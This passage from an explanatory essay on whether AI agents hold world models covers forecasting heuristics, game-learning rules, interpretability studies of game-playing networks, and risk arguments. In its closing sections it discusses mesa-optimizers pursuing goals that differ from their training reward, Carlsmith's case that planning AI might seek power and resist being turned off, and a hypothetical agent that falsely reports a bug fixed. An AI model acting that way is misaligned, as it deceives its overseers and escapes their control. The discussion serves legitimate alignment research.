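This memory could be a single bit recording whether the controls are swapped. A rule such as "if the last move went the wrong way, press the other button" would also solve ForkWorld. The paper's second theorem shows that the memory must contain the local transition probabilities only under the stronger condition that it holds enough information to estimate the value of extra goals that test predictions about the next step. The experiment also suggests that a more successful network need not hold more predictive knowledge. Among the networks with memory, the most successful one reached its goal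 88% of the time but carried less recoverable information about the results of moves at the fork than one that succeeded 75% of the time. A decoder using the first network's activity wrongly predicted 33% of these results, against 47% for always guessing the most common one. For the second network, the figures were 17% and 46%.

An agent can also represent its uncertainty about the change explicitly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks the probability of each possible shift as well as each possible current state. The paper proves that this addition preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on.

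### When the latest observation beats a large model

In 2009 Google researchers published Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated what share of visits to US doctors were for flu. It combined 45 search queries chosen from 50 million. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the official figures about a week late, whereas search data was available at once. In its first test, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. It then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google increased the number of queries to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more updates, Google shut the service down in 2015.

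Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share will equal the latest official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The test used CDC figures that included later revisions, which forecasters would not have had at the time. With the initial reports, the errors rose to 0.27 and 0.42. A regression that also used only the previous week's figure had an error of 0.24, slightly less than the heuristic's.

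They suggest several reasons for the result. Google's model had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, so it underestimated an epidemic that spread in summer. News reports may also have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. The heuristic uses neither old seasons nor searches, and its predictions have no variance from fitting because it has no parameters to fit.

Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that the heuristic wins because it is adaptable, not because it is simple. Suppose the robot's deliveries take 10 minutes on average, with independent random variation and a standard deviation of 1 minute. A fixed forecast of 10 minutes has an expected squared error of 1. Using the last delivery time as the forecast doubles this to 2, because both the last time and the next one vary. Then builders close a corridor and the average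 rises to 13 minutes. The fixed forecast now has an expected squared error of 3² + 1, or 10, on every delivery. Using the last delivery time gives an expected squared error of 11 on the first delivery after the change and 2 on each later one. Over the first ten deliveries after the change, the expected squared errors total 100 for the fixed forecast and 29 for the heuristic.

The fixed forecast is the simpler of these two rules and does much worse after the change. A complex model could also adapt if its designers made it correct itself when its recent forecasts were wrong. Castle points out that a highly complex method won the M4 forecasting competition, and that other research had found search data useful for predicting flu. The comparison therefore shows that Google's model was poor, but not that every large model would be less accurate than last week's figure.

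The recency heuristic also fails in some kinds of change. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number. Castle notes that simple rules of this kind also can't be used to compare policies. Causal models are designed to predict effects such as that of closing schools, which can't be inferred from last week's figure.

### Foreseen and unforeseen changes

The causal-model theorem and the flu results don't conflict, because the agent has different information in each case. Richens and Everitt's agent knows what the change is but has to make a good choice before seeing any of its results. The recency heuristic is wrong in the first week of a sudden jump, then recovers because the next report includes the jump's effect, even if nobody knows the cause. The heuristic suits problems where results come quickly and the first error does little harm. A doctor on the new ward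 might harm a patient before the first result came in.

A causal model can help with some changes that nobody has tested. If the robot knows separately how staff respond to the lamp and to a fire drill, it may be able to predict what happens when both occur at once. But this works only for changes to variables in the model. Richens and Everitt leave out changes that add new variables or alter which cases the agent sees. A model of flu searches could have accounted for news coverage only if someone had included it as a variable.

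Passing a set of test shifts therefore supports conclusions only about the variables those shifts affect. In the lamp example, a tester might move the lab, change the length of the corridor and vary the number of parcels without forcing the lamp on. A robot that believed the lamp summoned the staff could pass all those tests.

### Opponents that know the rule

An opponent can adapt to what the agent does, and may do so to exploit it. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, study how much such an opponent can hurt a player that follows a very simple rule. The player copies its opponent's last action if that action earned more than its own, and otherwise repeats its own last action. The games have two players with the same actions and payoffs.

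In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an imitator starts by cooperating against an opponent that always defects. It falls 5 points behind in the first round, then copies the defection and falls no further behind.

In rock-paper-scissors, however, an opponent can beat an imitator every round. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. The imitator then copies paper and loses to scissors, then copies scissors and loses to rock. Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can exploit imitation without limit if and only if the differences between the players' payoffs have this cyclical structure. Many games that economists study don't have it, including common models of price competition, public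 goods and arms races.

"Unbeatable" here refers only to how far the imitator falls behind its opponent. Two imitators that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma never fall behind each other, but each earns a third of what it would if both cooperated.

### Learning from regret

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe rules, known as *regret matching*, that also cope with rock-paper-scissors. In the simplest version, the player works out after t rounds how much more it would have earned per round by always playing action k:

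D(k) = (1/t) Σ [u(k, s) − u(a, s)]

The sum runs over the past rounds, where a is the action the player took in each round, s is what the others did, and u is the player's payoff. The formula gives the player's regret for not having played k. The player then chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no regret is positive, the player can choose any action.

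Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and that after ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors the player has −2 points. The opponent has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. Always playing paper would have earned 5 − 2 = 3 points, always playing rock −1, and always playing scissors −2. Subtracting the player's actual score from each of these gives total regrets of 5 for paper, 1 for rock and 0 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 5/6 and rock with probability 1/6.

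Whatever the other players do, the player's average payoff in the long run will be at least what the best fixed action would have earned against their moves. In rock-paper-scissors, that action always at least breaks even, so an opponent can't keep winning as it did against the imitator.

The player needs no forecast of its opponent because its probabilities make the expected changes in regret cancel out, whatever the opponent plays. If the opponent plays scissors next, for example, the player's expected payoff is −5/6 + 1/6, or −2/3. Its total regret for paper changes by −1 + 2/3 = −1/3 on average, and its regret for rock by 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. Weighted by the existing regrets, these changes sum to 5 × (−1/3) + 1 × (5/3) = 0. They would also cancel if the opponent played rock or paper. Since no move by the opponent can, on average, push the regrets further in the direction they already point,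 total regret grows at most in proportion to √t, and average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t.

Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure compares alternatives only with the player's last action, j. For each other action k, it calculates R(j, k), the average gain per round if the player had played k every time it played j, or zero if that is negative. The player switches to k with probability

R(j, k) / μ

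and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ is large enough to leave some chance of repeating. If everybody follows this procedure, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurs. This version is less secure against a hostile opponent, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that adversaries who know a player is using it could keep some of its regrets positive.

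The player has to know its own payoffs and see what the others do, but it doesn't need to know their payoffs or aims. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, presents a later version in which the player knows only which actions it can take and what it has earned so far, not even how many others are playing. The stored regrets contain some information about how the others have behaved, but the procedure doesn't predict what they will do next.

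### When the opponent reacts

These regrets hold the opponent's past moves fixed, although different actions might have led it to move differently. The two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 show why this matters. Programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds, and *tit-for-tat*, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, and it was the shortest program in the first tournament. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing, but it won by earning moderately high scores with many different ones.

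Later work showed that this success depended on the conditions. Axelrod found that a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second. Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move, each mistake can start a long series of retaliations, and their average falls from 3 points a round towards 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in the early 1990s that rules which sometimes forgive a defection, or which repeat a move after a good result and change it after a bad one, do better when players make mistakes.

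Suppose a regret-matching player meets tit-for-tat for 200 rounds. Defecting always earns more than cooperating against the same move: 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. So once the player has cooperated, it has positive regret only for not defecting, and it defects in every later round. A player that defects from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, 204 in total. It has no regret, because cooperating against the same recorded moves would have earned only 3 points. But a planner that predicted tit-for-tat's replies would cooperate until the last round and then defect, earning 602.

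The regret guarantee therefore holds even though the player earns only about a third of what it could have. A simple rule can do much better if it suits the opponent. Here, another tit-for-tat player would earn 600 without predicting anything. Against an opponent that always cooperates, tit-for-tat would also earn 600, but constant defection would earn 1,000.

In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a stricter measure, *policy regret*, which compares a player's score with what it would have scored if its opponent had reacted to different moves. They proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. The difficulty is that a player may lose points by testing how its opponent reacts. For example, tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator behave identically towards a player that has always cooperated. A single defection would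 distinguish them. If the player then went back to cooperating, it would lose only one point against tit-for-tat, scoring 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. But some opponents cooperate until the first defection and then defect for ever. Against one of those, the player would lose at least two points in every later round.

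## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers with a copy of a trained network can examine the activity inside it, whereas a player who wants to know whether an opponent will retaliate may have to provoke it and lose points. Researchers have mostly found represented states, meaning activity that tracks features of the environment. In a few game-playing networks they have also found parts of a planning model. Other networks predict well even though their predictions don't fit any coherent picture of the environment. Much of the detailed work is on small networks from 2022 to 2024, so it shows what training can produce, not what the largest current systems contain.

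### Probes, interventions and consistency tests

A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the numbers g that make up a network's activity in one place and gives each possible answer k a score

score(k) = wₖ · g

where training on labelled examples sets the weights wₖ. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. If the readings are right on new examples, the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it.

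The probe may also have worked out the answer itself. Suppose a large classifier is trained to name the room the delivery robot is in from a record of every door the robot tries and whether it opens. The classifier could succeed even if nothing in the robot kept track of rooms, because the record is enough to work out the room. Richens and colleagues raise this objection to probing in general, because it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and comparing them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network.

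In an *intervention*, researchers change the network's internal activity and observe what the network does next. They can set part of the activity to zero, replace it with activity from a different input, or push it in a direction they found with a probe. If a technician changed the robot's internal record from "lab" to "office" and the robot then behaved as it does in the office, the record would be a cause of its choices. But an edit may put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, and interventions test only the cases that researchers try.

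Richens and colleagues also see a risk of circular reasoning. An agent that responds sensibly to every edit of this kind is acting well under interventions, and by the theorem of Richens and Everitt, such an agent must already have a causal model. This objection applies to anyone who assumes the agent will respond sensibly, but it is weaker against researchers who measure the response, since they could have found that the edit made no difference.

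A *consistency test* compares how a robot behaves after taking two different routes to the same room with the same goal, and it needs no access to the network's internals. The robot should behave the same way after both routes. If it doesn't, it is not acting on one accurate model, though the test can't show whether the fault is in the model or in how the robot uses it.

### The board inside an Othello network

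In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. The network never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers retrained the network after leaving out every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, about a quarter of all possible games.

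Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on a trained network than on an untrained one, so the nonlinear probes might have been computing the board themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains the gap between the two kinds of probe. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe can read this easily. To name the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. A linear rule can't do this, because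 the same ownership means black on one turn and white on the next. The nonlinear probe had therefore supplied this one step of the calculation, but the network did represent the board.

The network also used its representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues edited its activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average with the edit was 0.06. The researchers had to edit several layers because the next layer partly reversed each edit.

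This is good evidence of a represented state that affects the network's output. That state alone isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, but the network and the probe together can predict transitions, because an observer could add a hypothetical move to the list and use the probe to read the resulting board. However, the network had learned only to continue games legally, and the experiments provide no evidence that it compares possible moves by their results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a measure that doesn't rely on labelled examples.

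Researchers who traced the original network's calculations in 2024 found many local rules where a programmer would have written one general procedure. One neuron applies roughly this rule: if someone has just played on square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Its response doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network contained a general procedure as well.

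The network's design may encourage this piecemeal approach. A person following a game updates the board after each move, but the network finishes working out a board only in its later layers, and its early layers can't use that result when they process the next move. It therefore has to reconstruct much of the board from the list of moves each time, in only eight layers.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

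Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program in which a network suggests moves and a separate search explores them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass. Even so, it reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

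The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should already matter when it chooses the first move.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker version's. They then copied the activity for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move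 lands, the largest effect from any other square averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One part of the network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single number, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, that controls this transfer. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A simple probe also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

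These results show more than a representation of the current state, because the activity concerns future moves and affects the network's choice. But the researchers selected positions that seemed to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it everywhere. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47% in the full collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. The experiments also follow only the best line of play, so they don't show that the network compares several lines.

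A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Playing strength generally rose from layer to layer, but in some puzzles the correct move appeared in a middle layer and then disappeared. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

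The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on the forgotten puzzles as on the solved ones. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's separate estimate of who would win also favoured the position after the correct move. The moves that the final layers rejected were usually risky. The solution to 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

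Preferring safe moves is probably sensible in most positions, but here that preference overrode a calculation that had found the checkmate. An observer who saw only the moves would wrongly conclude that the network had missed it. The network resembles the robot that has an exact table of the doors but always goes left because its search procedure is faulty.

### Planning learned without a model

The chess network may have learned to look ahead by imitation, since it was trained to match the moves that Leela's search preferred. An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban had no search to imitate. The player in this game pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

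*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that behaves as if it plans, even though its training was model-free and it had no simulator to consult. The agent is a DRC, a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Recurrent networks carry their activity forward from step to step. The paper looks inside the network for plans, for signs that the agent evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and for evidence that they affect what it does.

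For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square, but far outperformed probes that received the visible contents of the board. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent's activity first showed a direct route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions better.

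To test whether the plans mattered, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activity for squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route where it began:

new activity = g + wₖ

These are the shares of levels in which the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The comparison rows use random directions of a similar size.

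| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random comparison | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random comparison | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans came mainly from examples. A sceptic could also argue that its record of future moves only lists what it would do out of habit. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of these two objections by working out how plans form in a network of the same type.

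This network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that lines up with the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

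A plan begins with activity next to the boxes and the targets. Some of the network's weights then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes for the same box conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The weights that extend a path encode where a push will move a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks they trained separately.

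Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a planning model, and nobody designed it. The training was model-free, but the finished agent chooses at least partly by predicting outcomes. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but its procedure also solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent also learned to pace about before acting, which gave it more time to improve its plan.

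Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning. They found that its learned values differ slightly from the training reward. The reward includes a small penalty for every step, but the values don't encode path length. The agent still tends to take short routes because these connect first.

Sokoban is unusually favourable for learning to plan because its moves involve no chance, each push affects only nearby squares, and the designers gave the network a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

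The circuit work also supports part of the case against probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move as intended 53% of the time, while edits that used a probe did so 21% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes gave weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan. A probe can therefore correctly predict what an agent will do but identify the wrong cause.

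### Good predictions without a coherent model

Networks can also score almost perfectly on a prediction task without an accurate world model. In Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into seven columns, and a column is open until it holds six. Early in the game, a program that chose columns at random would almost always make legal moves without keeping any record of the board.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time. The researchers then tested whether the networks accepted the same continuations after two routes that reached the same junction and had the same destination, and whether they distinguished routes that ended at different junctions. The networks often failed these tests. A map reconstructed from their directions contained streets that don't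 exist, including some that would have to pass over other streets. When the researchers forced one network off its chosen route about once in a hundred turns, the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for similar failures in chess. They trained 24 transformers on lists of moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. They call a network *sound* if its preferred move is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. The networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

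Each network then played against an opponent that always moved legally but chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound, and most made an illegal move in nearly every game against at least one of the opponents tested. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against the opponent that tried to provoke one, and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

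One network, trained on 16 million games between people, did much better, making an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games against the same hostile opponent. But the figure rose to 86% when each game began with 30 random legal moves by each side, even though only the familiarity of the positions had changed. Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules don't depend on the number of moves played.

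A network fails the soundness test if it makes one illegal move anywhere, a standard few people could meet if they had to play from a list of moves without a board. Failing rules out a perfect model but not an approximate one. The increase on unfamiliar positions is stronger evidence that the network had learned rules suited to ordinary games.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board, and tested them against an opponent that tried to confuse the probe. When the networks trained on the largest collections made illegal moves in this test, only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. The networks therefore contained accurate information about the board that they did not use. Training a network to report the board while it learned to predict moves barely improved its soundness.

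These findings seem to contradict the Othello experiments, in which editing the board changed the predicted moves. One possible reason is that Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues began their edits in the middle layers. A network could use its board in the middle layers and still carry a copy to the last layer that no longer affects anything. The two groups also studied different games, so neither result shows whether, in general, the boards decoded from a network help determine its output or are by-products.

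In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newtonian mechanics. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best described them differed from one set of solar systems to another.

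That result is evidence against a model of the underlying physics, but it doesn't rule out every kind of "world model". Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be long before Newton explained why. If the transition function concerns only positions, a network that accurately predicts the next position approximates that function, at least for systems like those it was trained on. The network lacked knowledge that would transfer to a different question about the same planets, and a value-equivalent model is limited in a similar way.

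### Can a set of rules be a model?

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models, including versions of Llama 3, do simple arithmetic. They found many neurons that each applied a partial rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range or answers with a certain remainder when divided by a given number. They did not find a general procedure like the one children learn, or a memorized list of answers. For 226 − 68, a rule favouring answers from 150 to 180 and another favouring answers that end in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a rule with a narrower range leaves only 158. When the researchers disabled the neurons whose rules applied to a problem, accuracy on that problem fell more than when they disabled the same number of other rule neurons.

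Interpretability researchers call such rules heuristics, though no single rule makes a decision on its own, as take-the-best does. Some researchers suspect that neural networks contain only these rules and succeed on new problems by combining them in new ways.

One side of the dispute holds that a large enough set of rules is a model. The delivery robot's transition table is six separate rows with no formula connecting them, and it still counts as a world model. Othello has only 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, so a list of rules could cover them all. The 2024 analysis found neurons in three layers that detect about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the Othello network as having learned a hidden model of the rules and the board.

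People who think capable agents need world models can point out that training fits a collection of heuristics to the cases that come up, which leaves gaps in the unusual cases, where a model would be most useful. The heuristics are also hard to revise. If Othello's rules changed so that discs no longer flipped along diagonals, a programmer with one general procedure could delete a line, but the network would need changes to a great many neurons.

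*Agentic World Modeling* lists four capabilities that distinguish a world model from a mere predictor. A world model can simulate several steps, its predictions respond correctly to changes in the action and obey the environment's constraints, and an agent can use them to make decisions. A set of rules could meet all four conditions. The taxi networks fail on constraints because the streets they represent are impossible. The Othello network obeys the constraints almost perfectly on random games, but nobody has shown that it uses predictions to make decisions.

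A set of rules behaves more like a world model the more widely each rule applies and the better the rules combine. The Sokoban agent's planner also consists of small rules, such as "extend this path by one square" and "erase a path that meets a wall". These rules apply on every square, whereas the Othello rule about A4 applies in one place. They can also work in long chains, which is how the agent solved a level with 16 times the area of its training boards. The Sokoban network's design helps by applying the same weights across the whole grid. Researchers can test how widely a network's rules apply and how well they combine by trying the network on cases its training didn't cover.

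### Larger models and agents

Some of the same patterns appear in larger language models. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama 2. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced parts of the calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, much like the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. But when it wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes were active before it began the second line, and replacing one changed how it wrote the line. A single model can therefore use partial rules for one task and look ahead in another. The much stronger models that have since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku may do either task differently.

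The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for world models in language models as "growing" in behavioural, probing and mechanistic studies. However, its mechanistic examples are experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers edited an Othello network's internal representation of the board. Those experiments show that learning to predict a sequence can lead a network to represent the state behind it, but results from a network trained on 60 possible moves are weak evidence about a system that writes software.

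Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that agents built on language models have only implicit, fragmented world models. They divide what an agent needs into seven parts, including facts about the world, the effects of its tools, its own limits, and causes and effects. In their view, current agents have most of these only partially, and a causal model is "largely absent". They describe a hypothetical programming agent that fixes a faulty comparison in some code, accidentally restores the mistake in its next edit, and then reports that the problem is fixed. Such an agent may know a lot about programming but have no lasting record of what it has just done.

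The argument draws on published work, and the experiments that would test it are left to others. It does identify a practical problem in looking for an agent's world model, because the parts may be spread across the network's weights, the agent's instructions, stored notes, tools and the program that runs it. A probe of the network alone would miss a plan that the agent keeps in a file.

Developers can also train a language model to predict environments directly. Zhu distinguishes systems that use a separate model as a simulator from those in which one network learns both to predict and to act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, tries both. The team trained models on more than 10 million records of interactions with seven kinds of computer environment, such as terminals, websites and Android phones, to predict what each environment would return after an action. Agents that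 practised in the simulated environments improved more than agents that practised only in real ones. Training a model to predict before training it to act also improved its performance on seven agent tests.

The improvement suggests that the agents' usual training had left useful facts about their environments unlearned, or at least hard to use. It doesn't show that the improved agents predict the result of each action before choosing it, because they could have learned better habits from the same data.

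The theorems also leave open whether an agent uses its world model. Richens and colleagues write that Theorem 1 proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use". Outsiders could apply the researchers' recovery procedure even to a system whose weights are secret, but the procedure can't distinguish an agent that plans from the robot with the stored list of answers. To do that, someone with access to the agent's internals would have to change a prediction and see whether the agent's choice changed too.

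## What follows for forecasts about AI agents

Several well-known arguments about the dangers of AI concern agents that choose actions by predicting their consequences. The arguments give different reasons for expecting such agents and require the agents to have slightly different kinds of world model.

### Three arguments and their premises

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider whether training could produce a network that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. That objective might not be the one its developers trained for. If every door in an agent's training mazes is red, the agent may learn to look for red things instead of doors, and keep finding them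 skilfully in mazes where the doors are blue. An agent that searches over plans has to predict what each would lead to, so the argument applies only to agents with a planning model. Hubinger and colleagues stress that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is searching internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, but the cap itself does no searching.

They expect search to appear when tasks vary widely, and illustrate this with a toy model. Training narrows down the possible policies, and each bit of "optimization power" halves the number that remain. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that adds x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

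(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best value of x is N/2. With two situations, search supplies 1 bit out of about 500. With 60, it supplies 30 out of about 32.

The result depends on the assumption that no policy works in more than one situation. But in Tetris, one ranking of eight features settles most decisions. If a single tuned policy worked everywhere, training wouldn't have to be split between situations, and the best x in this example would be half a bit for any N. Variety therefore favours search only when different situations need different responses.

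In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worries that agents with many different objectives would find power over people useful. His argument concerns systems that plan "on the basis of models of the world", and whose models cover "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power over humans". Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The argument doesn't cover AlphaGo, which plans but has a model of only a Go board.

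A system meets Carlsmith's standard for planning if it works enough like a planner that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. A planning model would qualify, but so might a large set of learned rules that responded to new routes to power as a planner would. Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of planning, and says it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if systems that don't plan could do the same work. He also warns that people have often been wrong to predict that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task.

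John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) sets out a programme for finding *selection theorems*, which are proofs that any agent performing well enough on given tasks must have a certain internal structure or content. His *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes a theorem that would show that if a system robustly steers "far-away parts of the world" into a small set of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process, as distinct parts with narrow connections to everything else. This is a planning model in a stricter sense than Carlsmith needs. Wentworth would not accept a proof that a system only behaves as if it had these parts, or one that assumes the agent can see the whole state, so Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues wouldn't count.

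*Behavior versus structure* explains why the programme studies agents' structure as well as their behaviour. An agent that has acted like a planner on the inputs people have tried may not do so on others unless it is also built like one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a 2024 project that was too short for its members to find and prove a version of the theorem.

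In a comment on Wentworth's 2022 post, Alex Flint describes a possible counterexample, an agent that plans well without ever storing its beliefs. The delivery robot could work this way. It would make up a table of door probabilities, check how well the table fits past experience, and adjust its plan towards what would work if the table were right, by more if the fit is good. It would then discard the table and make up another. Eventually its plan would be as good as one based on its best estimate of the doors, even though it never stores that estimate. This takes more computation, so Flint suggests trying to prove that the most efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate.

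### What scores on unfamiliar games show

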